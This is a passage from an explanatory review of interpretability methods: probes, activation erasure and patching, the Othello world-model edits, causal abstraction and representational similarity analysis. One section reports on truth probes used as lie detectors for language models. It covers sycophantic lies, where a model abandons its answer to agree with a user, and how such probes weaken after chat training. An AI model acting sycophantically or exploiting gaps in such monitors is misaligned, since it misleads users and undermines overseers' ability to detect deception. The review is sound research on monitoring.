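Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe may already give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after these 100 examples. The other 900 labels take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If the probe has to memorise the labels, it may still give the correct answer a probability of only 0.5 until it has been trained on 500 examples. The next 400 labels then take 400 bits and the last 500 take 76, for a total of 576, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

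Another version of the method counts the bits needed to describe the trained probe and adds the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov used it to compare real parts of speech with Hewitt and Liang's random tags:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
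| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The random tags took far more bits with all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, and accuracy was higher for them with eight of the ten. The method also removed unneeded units from the probe. On the first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

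Code length also distinguished trained ELMo from a version with random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech on the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, while the online code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The two ways of measuring code length did not always agree. When the task was to decide whether two phrases referred to the same thing, the online code was shorter for the trained second layer (55,000 bits) than for the random one (65,000 bits), but the other code was slightly shorter for the random one.

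Ivanova and colleagues recommend description length for measuring how easily a probe can extract a feature, rather than whether it can extract it at all. Description length therefore measures usable information better than accuracy does, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

### Properties that are useless to the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes find only information that a network needs. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, they used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks choose an answer. The researchers then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences.

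These are the results for one type of network. All the networks took the same test of their main task, and guessing would have given the probe 50%:

| Training data | Starting word vectors | Accuracy on the main task | Accuracy of the tense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tenses | Pretrained | 63.5% | 82.9% |
| Past tense only | Pretrained | 65.1% | 82.8% |
| Mixed tenses | Random | 57.2% | 63.8% |
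| Past tense only | Random | 60.9% | 63.1% |

Making tense useless for the network's task hardly affected the probe's accuracy. Most of that accuracy seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, which already contained information about tense before the network learned its task. But the probe still beat guessing when the word vectors started out random. The automatic method used to find past-tense sentences agreed with an existing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained in the training data.

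A second experiment avoided this problem by using strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. The "c" had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. The probe became less accurate as they made the network smaller, which suggests that a network with little spare capacity may discard more of the information it doesn't need.

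The experimenters knew that the task did not require this information, so the result directly supports Ritchie and colleagues' objection. The information is like a trace in the brain that the brain doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues add that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. That is more plausible for networks than for fMRI, since the probe has access to every activation, but a network might still carry the information in a form that the probe can't decode.

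### Choosing a probe for a purpose

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that both fields agree that "decodability alone is often insufficient" for understanding what a feature does in a system. They cite Ritchie and colleagues for the point that artefacts in the data can explain a decoder's success, although Ritchie and colleagues' main argument also covers real signals that the brain ignores. Their advice is to choose a probe according to the question:

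| Question | Suggested probe |
|---|---|
| Can anything predict the feature from the activations? | A decoder of any complexity |
| Which of two sets of features better describes the activations? | An encoding model |
| Where should researchers intervene? | Either kind |
| Could a later stage easily use the feature? | A decoder that resembles the later stage |
| Has the network organised the feature in a simple way? | Either kind, in the simplest form that works |

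Much of the disagreement about simple and complex probes comes from mixing up these questions. A complex probe is suitable for testing whether a language model's activations contain information about the sizes of objects, but its success is little evidence that the model could use that information. Baker and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers commonly use "representation" in the permissive Level 1 sense, in which a successful probe is enough to show that a model represents something.

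### Truth in large language models

Since 2023, much of the debate about probes has been about truth. If a language model had one internal signal for whether a statement is true, a probe might detect when the model says something false. A linear probe tests for such a signal along one direction in activation space. These probes are often nearly perfect on statements like those they were trained on, so researchers now focus on whether they also work on other kinds of statements.

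Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they systematically labelled true statements false and false ones true.

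This is what would happen if the early probes detected whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so such a probe would label the negated statement false when it is true. A score far below chance is evidence of which feature the probe is using, as with a decoder that labels an elephant "non-living" because it has learned size.

Probes from the middle layers also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues traced the change by comparing a direction that reverses under negation with one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues had found that truth occupied two dimensions at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues think this two-dimensional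 structure was a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal fact about how language models represent truth.

Even the later probes generalised much less well to statements that took several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Probes trained on such statements, or on arithmetic, were accurate only in later layers. Telling the model to assess whether each statement was correct changed the direction the probes found.

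Ying, Ravfogel, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

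The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore have scored near 0, and one that tracked honesty in context near 1, but the result fits neither prediction.

Yet a single linear probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of statement fails to find it. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject.

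The combined probe could succeed even if the model has no general truth signal. Suppose one unit is +1 for true facts, −1 for false facts and 0 for sycophantic answers, while another does the same for sycophantic answers and is 0 for facts. A probe that adds the two units will work on both datasets, although neither unit tracks truth in general. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. A better test would be to train the probe on all but one kind of statement and test it on the kind left out.

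### Comparing the directions that probes find

The angle between two probes' weight vectors, which researchers often use to compare them, can be misleading. Suppose one probe has weights of 1 and 5 on two units and another has weights of 1 and −5. The cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. But if the second unit hardly ever changes, its weight makes almost no difference, and the probes will give nearly the same answers.

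Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probes with weights a and b, and test activations with covariance matrix Σ, their measure is:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

If the two units in the example vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the similarity is 0.9975/1.0025, or more than 0.99. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two truth probes with different weights may therefore detect much the same thing, and a large angle between them is weak evidence that the model has separate notions of truth.

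### Features that are easier to find

Probes test for the features that researchers think of, and some features are much easier to notice than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to output two independent facts about a list of 32 binary inputs, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists.

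For each feature, the researchers measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output it explained:

share explained = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variation)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a result in which an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in a network's activity and a hard one only about 5%, although both mattered equally to the network's output. A plot of the largest patterns in the activity would suggest that the network computed only the easy feature.

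A probe trained to find the hard feature could still succeed, because the network's own output is a linear read-out of the same activations. The difference matters more when the recordings are noisy. Suppose one unit's activation is +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and another's is +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. With exact recordings, a decoder identifies both features perfectly. With measurement noise of standard deviation 2, its accuracy is 93% for the easy feature and 69% for the hard one. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the system represents the easy feature better. Brain recordings could also lead to this mistake if brains have similar biases, but Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether brains do.

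The bias comes partly from the order in which a network learns features. When the researchers taught a network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Features that appeared less often in the training data also explained less of the variation. The bias also depended on the type of network. In one experiment with pictures, some networks favoured colour and others shape, although all of them learned to report both.

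Networks that behave identically can also compute a hard feature in different ways. Suppose a network must output whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It could compute "at least one is on" and "both are on" in its middle layer, then subtract the second from the first. Or it could compute "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", then add them. A probe for "both are on" succeeds on the middle layer of the first network but fails on the second, where the middle layer has the same activity whether both inputs are on or neither is.

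A system might use information that no ordinary probe could find. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step of the computation depends on the data, but the intermediate states are designed to be unreadable without the key. Lampinen and colleagues add that the technique is generally too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason why brains and networks tend towards simpler formats.

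### When a probe is good evidence

Probes are most convincing when a simple one succeeds on a trained network and does much worse on an untrained one, because this shows that training made the information easier to extract. Ivanova and colleagues argue that finding such simple structure in a highly nonlinear network is informative, since nothing forced the network to develop it. A simple probe's success therefore supports a claim about usable information more strongly than a complex probe's success would.

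A probe's success on a new kind of input is further evidence that the network represents the feature, especially where the obvious shortcuts would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe succeeds 90% of the time when a network represents a feature and 80% of the time when it doesn't, so that success has a Bayes factor of only about 1.1. If the probe must also work on negated statements and unfamiliar subjects, the figures might fall to 70% and 10%, which would raise the Bayes factor to 7. A harder test can therefore give stronger evidence even though the probe passes it less often.

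More capable models tend to pass more of these tests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether truth probes generalised to negated statements on six topics. The probes failed on all six with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probe design also made little difference in the more capable models, which is hard to explain if the successes came mainly from the probes rather than the models' activations.

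Other changes still cause failures. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes for medical questions largely kept working when the style of language changed, but broke down when the questions came from a different collection, even when both collections contained only exam questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews several other studies in which truth probes transferred poorly or were sensitive to paraphrases and typos, though training on varied datasets helped.

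A probe that generalises may still detect something the network doesn't use. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding truth directions to its activations as it answered factual questions. Most subject-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. Still, the direction that best detected falsehoods across subjects was not the best for changing the model's answers.

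A signal can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it, as long as it keeps accompanying the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. That link can change with further training. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.59 afterwards. They recommend training lie detectors on the most varied data possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

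## Intervening on network activations

To test whether a network uses the information a probe has found, a researcher can change that information and see whether the network's output changes. Brain stimulation works on the same principle, but in an artificial network the researcher can control every activation and rerun the rest of the computation on the same input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that interventions sometimes provide evidence, which probing lacks, that the network uses the information. Researchers mostly intervene by erasing a decoded direction, shifting activations along it, or swapping activations between inputs.

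### Erasing a direction

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1 for one input and 1 and 3 for another, and a probe tells the inputs apart by subtracting the second activation from the first. To erase this information, a researcher removes the part of each pattern that lies along the probe's direction. Both patterns become 2 and 2, and the probe can no longer distinguish them. If a later unit performs the same subtraction as the probe, its result changes from 2 or −2 to 0, and the network should do worse at any task that depends on it. If the only later unit adds the two activations, its result is 4 both before and after the erasure, so the network's behaviour doesn't change.

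In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. One erasure rarely removes everything a linear probe can use, so they trained a probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's final stage and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

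A drop in accuracy suggests that BERT uses the property, but any damage to the activations might also cause one. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. These are their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
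|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

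Probes could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. So the later part of the network didn't use this decodable information for its task. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than erasing random directions did.

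Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task. This broader claim is less secure because it rests on six properties, and erasing more directions always produced a larger drop in word accuracy. For grammatical relations, they erased 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random erasure did almost as much damage. Subtracting the effect of random erasure from each drop gives a rank correlation of about 0.6 between probe accuracy and importance, but six properties are too few to establish that relationship either.

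They also gave BERT's final stage the correct labels for the erased property and retrained it. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech, so the missing labels could explain most of the damage. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the erasure had also removed other information.

### Shifting activations: the Othello network

Erasure shows whether a network does worse without some information. A researcher can learn more by changing the information to a different value, most simply by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations. If the output changes to what the new value implies, the network probably uses the feature. If the output stays the same, or the network makes more mistakes of every kind, the edit is not evidence that the network uses it.

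The best-known test involves Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", not the board or the rules, and the model learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93% before.

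The network had not simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

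To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe decoded a different disc there. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise recover the original board from unedited activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missed legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 edits, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it.

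Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned how to handle these positions from example games, so this result is hard to explain unless the network calculates legal moves from something like the state of the board.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to decode the wrong feature. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether the disc is black depends on both this and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can give the answer. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%.

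This also made the edits much simpler. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector for the square and its new state, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The edits are evidence about what the activations represent, as well as whether the network uses them. Flipping the disc on a given square makes different moves legal in different games, depending on the other discs. The effect of the added vector likewise depended on the rest of the board. If the vector simply raised the probability of certain moves, it would have raised the same ones in every game.

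However, the network doesn't always rely on the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also has simpler methods for positions with few empty squares. Edits still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. A network can therefore use a representation without depending on it for everything it does.

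Othello has fixed rules and a known board, so researchers can work out exactly what an edit should change. It is much harder to predict how an edit should change a large language model's answers to ordinary questions, so the small and mixed effects that Ying and colleagues got by shifting Llama's activations along truth directions are harder to interpret.

### Swapping activations between inputs

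Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves one component's activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with the saved activations in place of that component's own. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

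If the model still answers "Rome", the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have taken over its role. Some components become active only when another one fails, so a swap that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't normally use the information.

Replacing a whole component helps to show where the relevant information is, but it transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. To test a more specific claim about content, a researcher can swap only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. If p is the position of the saved activations along the direction v, and q is the position of the current ones, the new activations are:

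new activations = current activations + (p − q) × v

Researchers can use a probe to find the direction, or they can search for the direction whose swap most reliably changes the output as desired. The search has a clear advantage over decoding because it selects directions by their effect on the network. But selecting for effects can also mislead researchers, because the search may find one that doesn't occur when the network runs normally.

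### Harding's conditions for representation

Interventions show that an internal state affects what a network does, but philosophers usually require more of a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

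Harding gives each condition a test. The information condition requires that a probe can predict the property on new inputs, and the use condition requires that reducing the information makes the output worse in the expected way. If a model uses the information that "man" is singular to continue a sentence with "is" rather than "are", removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. A switch to "was" would not count as the expected effect, because "was" is also singular.

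To test for misrepresentation, a researcher starts with a model's mistake and tries to correct it. Suppose a model judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a probe indicates that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations to indicate a noun. If the model now judges the sentence more grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

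These tests also require the intervention to leave other properties unchanged, which none of the three procedures guarantees. Harding points out that erasing one property can disturb others that share its directions, and that a nonlinear probe may still detect the property after all the linear information about it is gone. Adjusting activations until a probe's output changes can also affect other properties, so Harding suggests penalising adjustments that change the outputs of probes for those properties. Swapping assumes that the two inputs differ in only one relevant property and that the network correctly represented that property for the input that supplied the activations.

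The Othello network clearly meets the information condition. It also meets the use condition, although Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues replaced information rather than reducing it. Replacement is the more convincing test because general damage could make a network predict worse moves but would be unlikely to produce the legal moves for a different board. The interventions also seem to have had small side effects. Legal moves depend on discs all over the board, so disturbing the network's information about other squares would have caused more than a tenth of an error on average.

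The condition about misrepresentation is harder to assess. After an edit, the board decoded from the activations differs from the one the moves produced, and the network predicts moves that are legal on the false board. This shows that the activations can misrepresent the game, which is all that Harding's definition requires. But the researchers created the error themselves. Harding's test would start from the network's own illegal predictions, check whether the probes decoded a disc incorrectly, and see whether correcting it made the prediction legal. The network trained on random games makes only about one such mistake in 10,000 predictions. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5% of the time, so it would provide many more cases.

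In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) doubts that misrepresentation should be a condition for representation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help explain failure, as representation helps explain success. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto with accurate highways and errors everywhere else serves a driver who stays on the highways as well as a perfect map would. Something similar may happen late in an Othello game, when probes recover the board less accurately but the network can still find legal moves.

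Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. A map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets between any two parts of the city, not just how they make one journey. Yetman therefore requires that the information in a state enable robust behaviour in general towards whatever the state represents, and that the state help cause that behaviour. On this view, the Othello edits leave open whether the edited states are representations, because they test only the task on which the network was trained.

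*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test for this wider use. It starts from the idea that a network that has learned how some part of the world works should apply that knowledge when it learns something new. The paper's "inductive bias probe" involves repeatedly training a network on small artificial datasets that fit a proposed model of the world, then examining how it extends what it has learned to other cases. For example, if a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws, its predictions on related new problems should tend to obey them.

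In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a network learned a new task whose answers depended only on the board, and it relied on its board representation, it should give the same answer for all of these sequences. A network that used its board representation only to find legal moves could pass the editing test but fail this one. Predicting well on the original task does not guarantee that a network will pass either test.

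### Pathways that are normally dormant

Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping activations along one direction can change a network's output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x. The output is the sum of these activations weighted by 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but its activation is always 0.

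Suppose that the input is 2, so the activations are 2, 0 and 2, and a researcher swaps in activations from an input of 6 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the inputs and the second doesn't differ, so the swap adds half of that difference, 2, to each unit. The activations become 4, 2 and 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The network behaves as if its input had been 6, although the third unit hasn't changed. The information about the new input came from the disconnected first unit, but it changed the output through the dormant second unit.

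This also happened in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the last word of sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John are at a store and John gives some milk to someone, the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues searched two places for a direction that carried this signal. One was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The other was a block of units inside the eighth layer that the earlier work had not found to contribute much.

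They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, on a scale where 100% removes the preference completely:

| What they swapped | Block in the eighth layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations there | −8% | 124% |
| Only the direction they found | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Swapping a single direction in the block had a large effect, while swapping all of the block's activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared without its disconnected part, even though swapping that part alone did nothing. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. The direction in the residual stream worked almost as well without its disconnected part, as expected if the model normally uses that direction.

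Such directions may be easy to find. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that block can't affect the rest of the network, so a search has many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common in such blocks when they lie between two components that exchange information.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for the three-unit network. With a different set of axes for its hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become the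 disconnected and dormant pair. But they reply that in GPT-2 the new axes would have to mix activations from different components, which describes the model less naturally.

Comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole residual stream is useful whichever side is right. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than the full swap. A large effect from a direction therefore doesn't show how much the network normally relies on it. Checking that the edited activations have a normal size doesn't solve the problem, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations farther than a full swap would.

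The objection is less damaging to the Othello results. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes instead of searching for whatever changed the output, and they edited the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. The illusion is still possible, because a probe can put weight on a unit that never varies without losing accuracy, and adding the probe's weights to the activations could then switch that unit on. But to explain the results, a dormant pathway would also have to produce the right legal moves for hundreds of different boards.

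### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. It might store whether each pair matches separately, then compare the two stored answers. For an input in which only the first pair matches, the correct output is "no". If a researcher replaces the stored answer for the first pair with one from an input where that pair differs, both stored answers should now indicate a mismatch, and the output should change to "yes". The researcher makes many such swaps and counts how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

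To do this, the researcher needs a mapping that shows which part of the activations stores each answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, it can make any network fit any algorithm for the task. Their proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, such as that the network solves the task and that each layer preserves all the information about the input.

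That last assumption makes the result possible. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from the pattern and calculate what the algorithm would have stored. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The mapping itself then performs the algorithm, much as a powerful decoder trained on the retina would itself recognise objects.

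Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. On the comparison task, linear mappings fitted the algorithm less well in the network's third layer than in the first two, but nonlinear mappings fitted almost perfectly in all three. Even in networks with random weights, more than 80% of swaps had the predicted result under the most complex mapping. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. A nonlinear mapping fitted the proposed algorithm perfectly in models with random weights, which could not do the task.

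A perfect score with a flexible mapping is therefore almost no evidence that the network follows the algorithm. But when the proposed algorithm simply stored a copy of the first item, the score stayed around 50% even with a nonlinear mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the mapping's limited capacity. As with probes, success with a simple mapping is more informative about the network than success with a complex one. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer mapping worked throughout training, one- and two-layer mappings reached a perfect score only later, and a linear mapping came close only once training was complete.

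Researchers could avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, but they would then need a reason to think that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly, and see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends the linear restriction. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly nonlinear way, but as of August 2025 no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation as a variable in its computations. This supports linear mappings as a working assumption for language models, though researchers who look mainly for linear representations are less likely to find any other kind.

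Work on the Othello network shows what the assumption can contribute. Li and colleagues' edits relied on a nonlinear probe, so the probe could have been supplying some of the structure. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a fixed vector for each square and state, and a fixed vector can't compute the board state or the legal moves.

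## What matching geometry shows in brains and networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the distances between a system's responses, so a researcher doesn't have to choose one feature and train a decoder to find it. The objection that decoders are greedy still applies to RSA, because these distances largely determine how well decoders can perform. Two systems can also have matching distances for very different reasons.

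### From distance to decoding accuracy

Suppose that two equally common stimuli produce average patterns a distance D apart, and that each neuron's activity also has independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation s. As Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen explain, the best decoder uses only each trial's position along the straight line through the two average patterns. Variation at right angles to that line is pure noise. The positions along the line form two bell curves with their peaks D apart, and the best boundary lies halfway between them. The decoder makes a mistake only when noise pushes a trial more than D/2 towards the other stimulus. Therefore:

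accuracy = Φ(D / 2s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its mean. If D = 2s, the accuracy is Φ(1), or about 84%.

The formula turns a dissimilarity matrix into a table of decoding accuracies. For the imaginary brain region with two voxels in the first section, noise with a standard deviation of 2 would give these results:

| Pair | Distance | Accuracy |
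|---|---|---|
| Face and cat | 1.0 | 60% |
| House and chair | 2.2 | 71% |
| Cat and house | 4.2 | 86% |
| Face and house | 5.0 | 89% |
| Cat and chair | 5.4 | 91% |
| Face and chair | 5.8 | 93% |

Real noise is rarely so simple, because a neuron's responses usually vary more when it fires faster, and neighbouring neurons or voxels share some of their noise. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen recommend taking the square root of firing rates to deal with the changing variability. For the shared noise, they recommend rescaling the patterns so that the noise is roughly equal and independent.

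Noise also makes measured distances too large. Two stimuli that produce identical average patterns will still seem some distance apart, because their noise differs. To correct this, researchers can multiply the difference they measure in one half of the data by the difference in the other half. If the true difference is zero and the two measurements are +1 and −1, squaring each gives 1, but multiplying them together gives −1. Over many measurements, the products average to zero, which matches the true difference.

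### Many decoders in one matrix

The matrix also determines how well a decoder can sort stimuli into groups. In the example, the average squared distance between a living thing (the face or the cat) and an object (the house or the chair) is (25 + 34 + 18 + 29)/4 = 26.5. Subtracting a quarter of the squared distance between the two members of each group, 0.25 and 1.25, leaves 25. A researcher could therefore calculate that the centres of the two groups are 5 apart without seeing the activity of either voxel.

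Once all the distances between patterns are fixed, the arrangement can only shift, rotate or flip as a whole, and a linear decoder can compensate for these changes by adjusting its weights and threshold. Two systems with the same distances and the same simple noise therefore support exactly the same linear decoding, provided the decoder has access to every neuron. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen add that the same is true for nonlinear decoders that can rotate and shift the patterns.

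Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, found a similar link for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure for comparing layers of neural networks. Suppose a researcher gives each stimulus a random number, then trains one linear decoder to predict these numbers from system X and another to predict them from system Y. The researcher measures how well the decoders' outputs agree and averages this agreement over many sets of random numbers. With a suitable penalty on large weights, and after scaling to a range from 0 to 1, this average is the CKA score. A different penalty gives another common measure, based on canonical correlation analysis.

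An average over random tasks gives no special weight to the few tasks that matter to an animal or a network. Two systems could agree well on average and still disagree on one of those tasks. Harvey and colleagues show how to calculate the worst agreement over all tasks as well as the average. They ask what similar geometry implies about similar function and answer "Potentially, not very much", though they consider linear decodability a reasonable but imperfect guide to function.

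Like the decoders it summarises, RSA can therefore pick up differences between activity patterns that a later neuron can't detect. In the earlier example, a later neuron can't tell two gratings apart because it adds the two responses, but the patterns are still 2.8 apart in activity space.

The usual RSA score also ignores the overall size of the distances between activity patterns, which affects how well a decoder performs. If every distance in region A is a tenth of the corresponding distance in region B, the two regions' distance matrices correlate perfectly. But if both regions are equally noisy, a decoder that could tell two stimuli apart 84% of the time in B would manage only 54% in A.

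### Proxy vehicles and provisional representations

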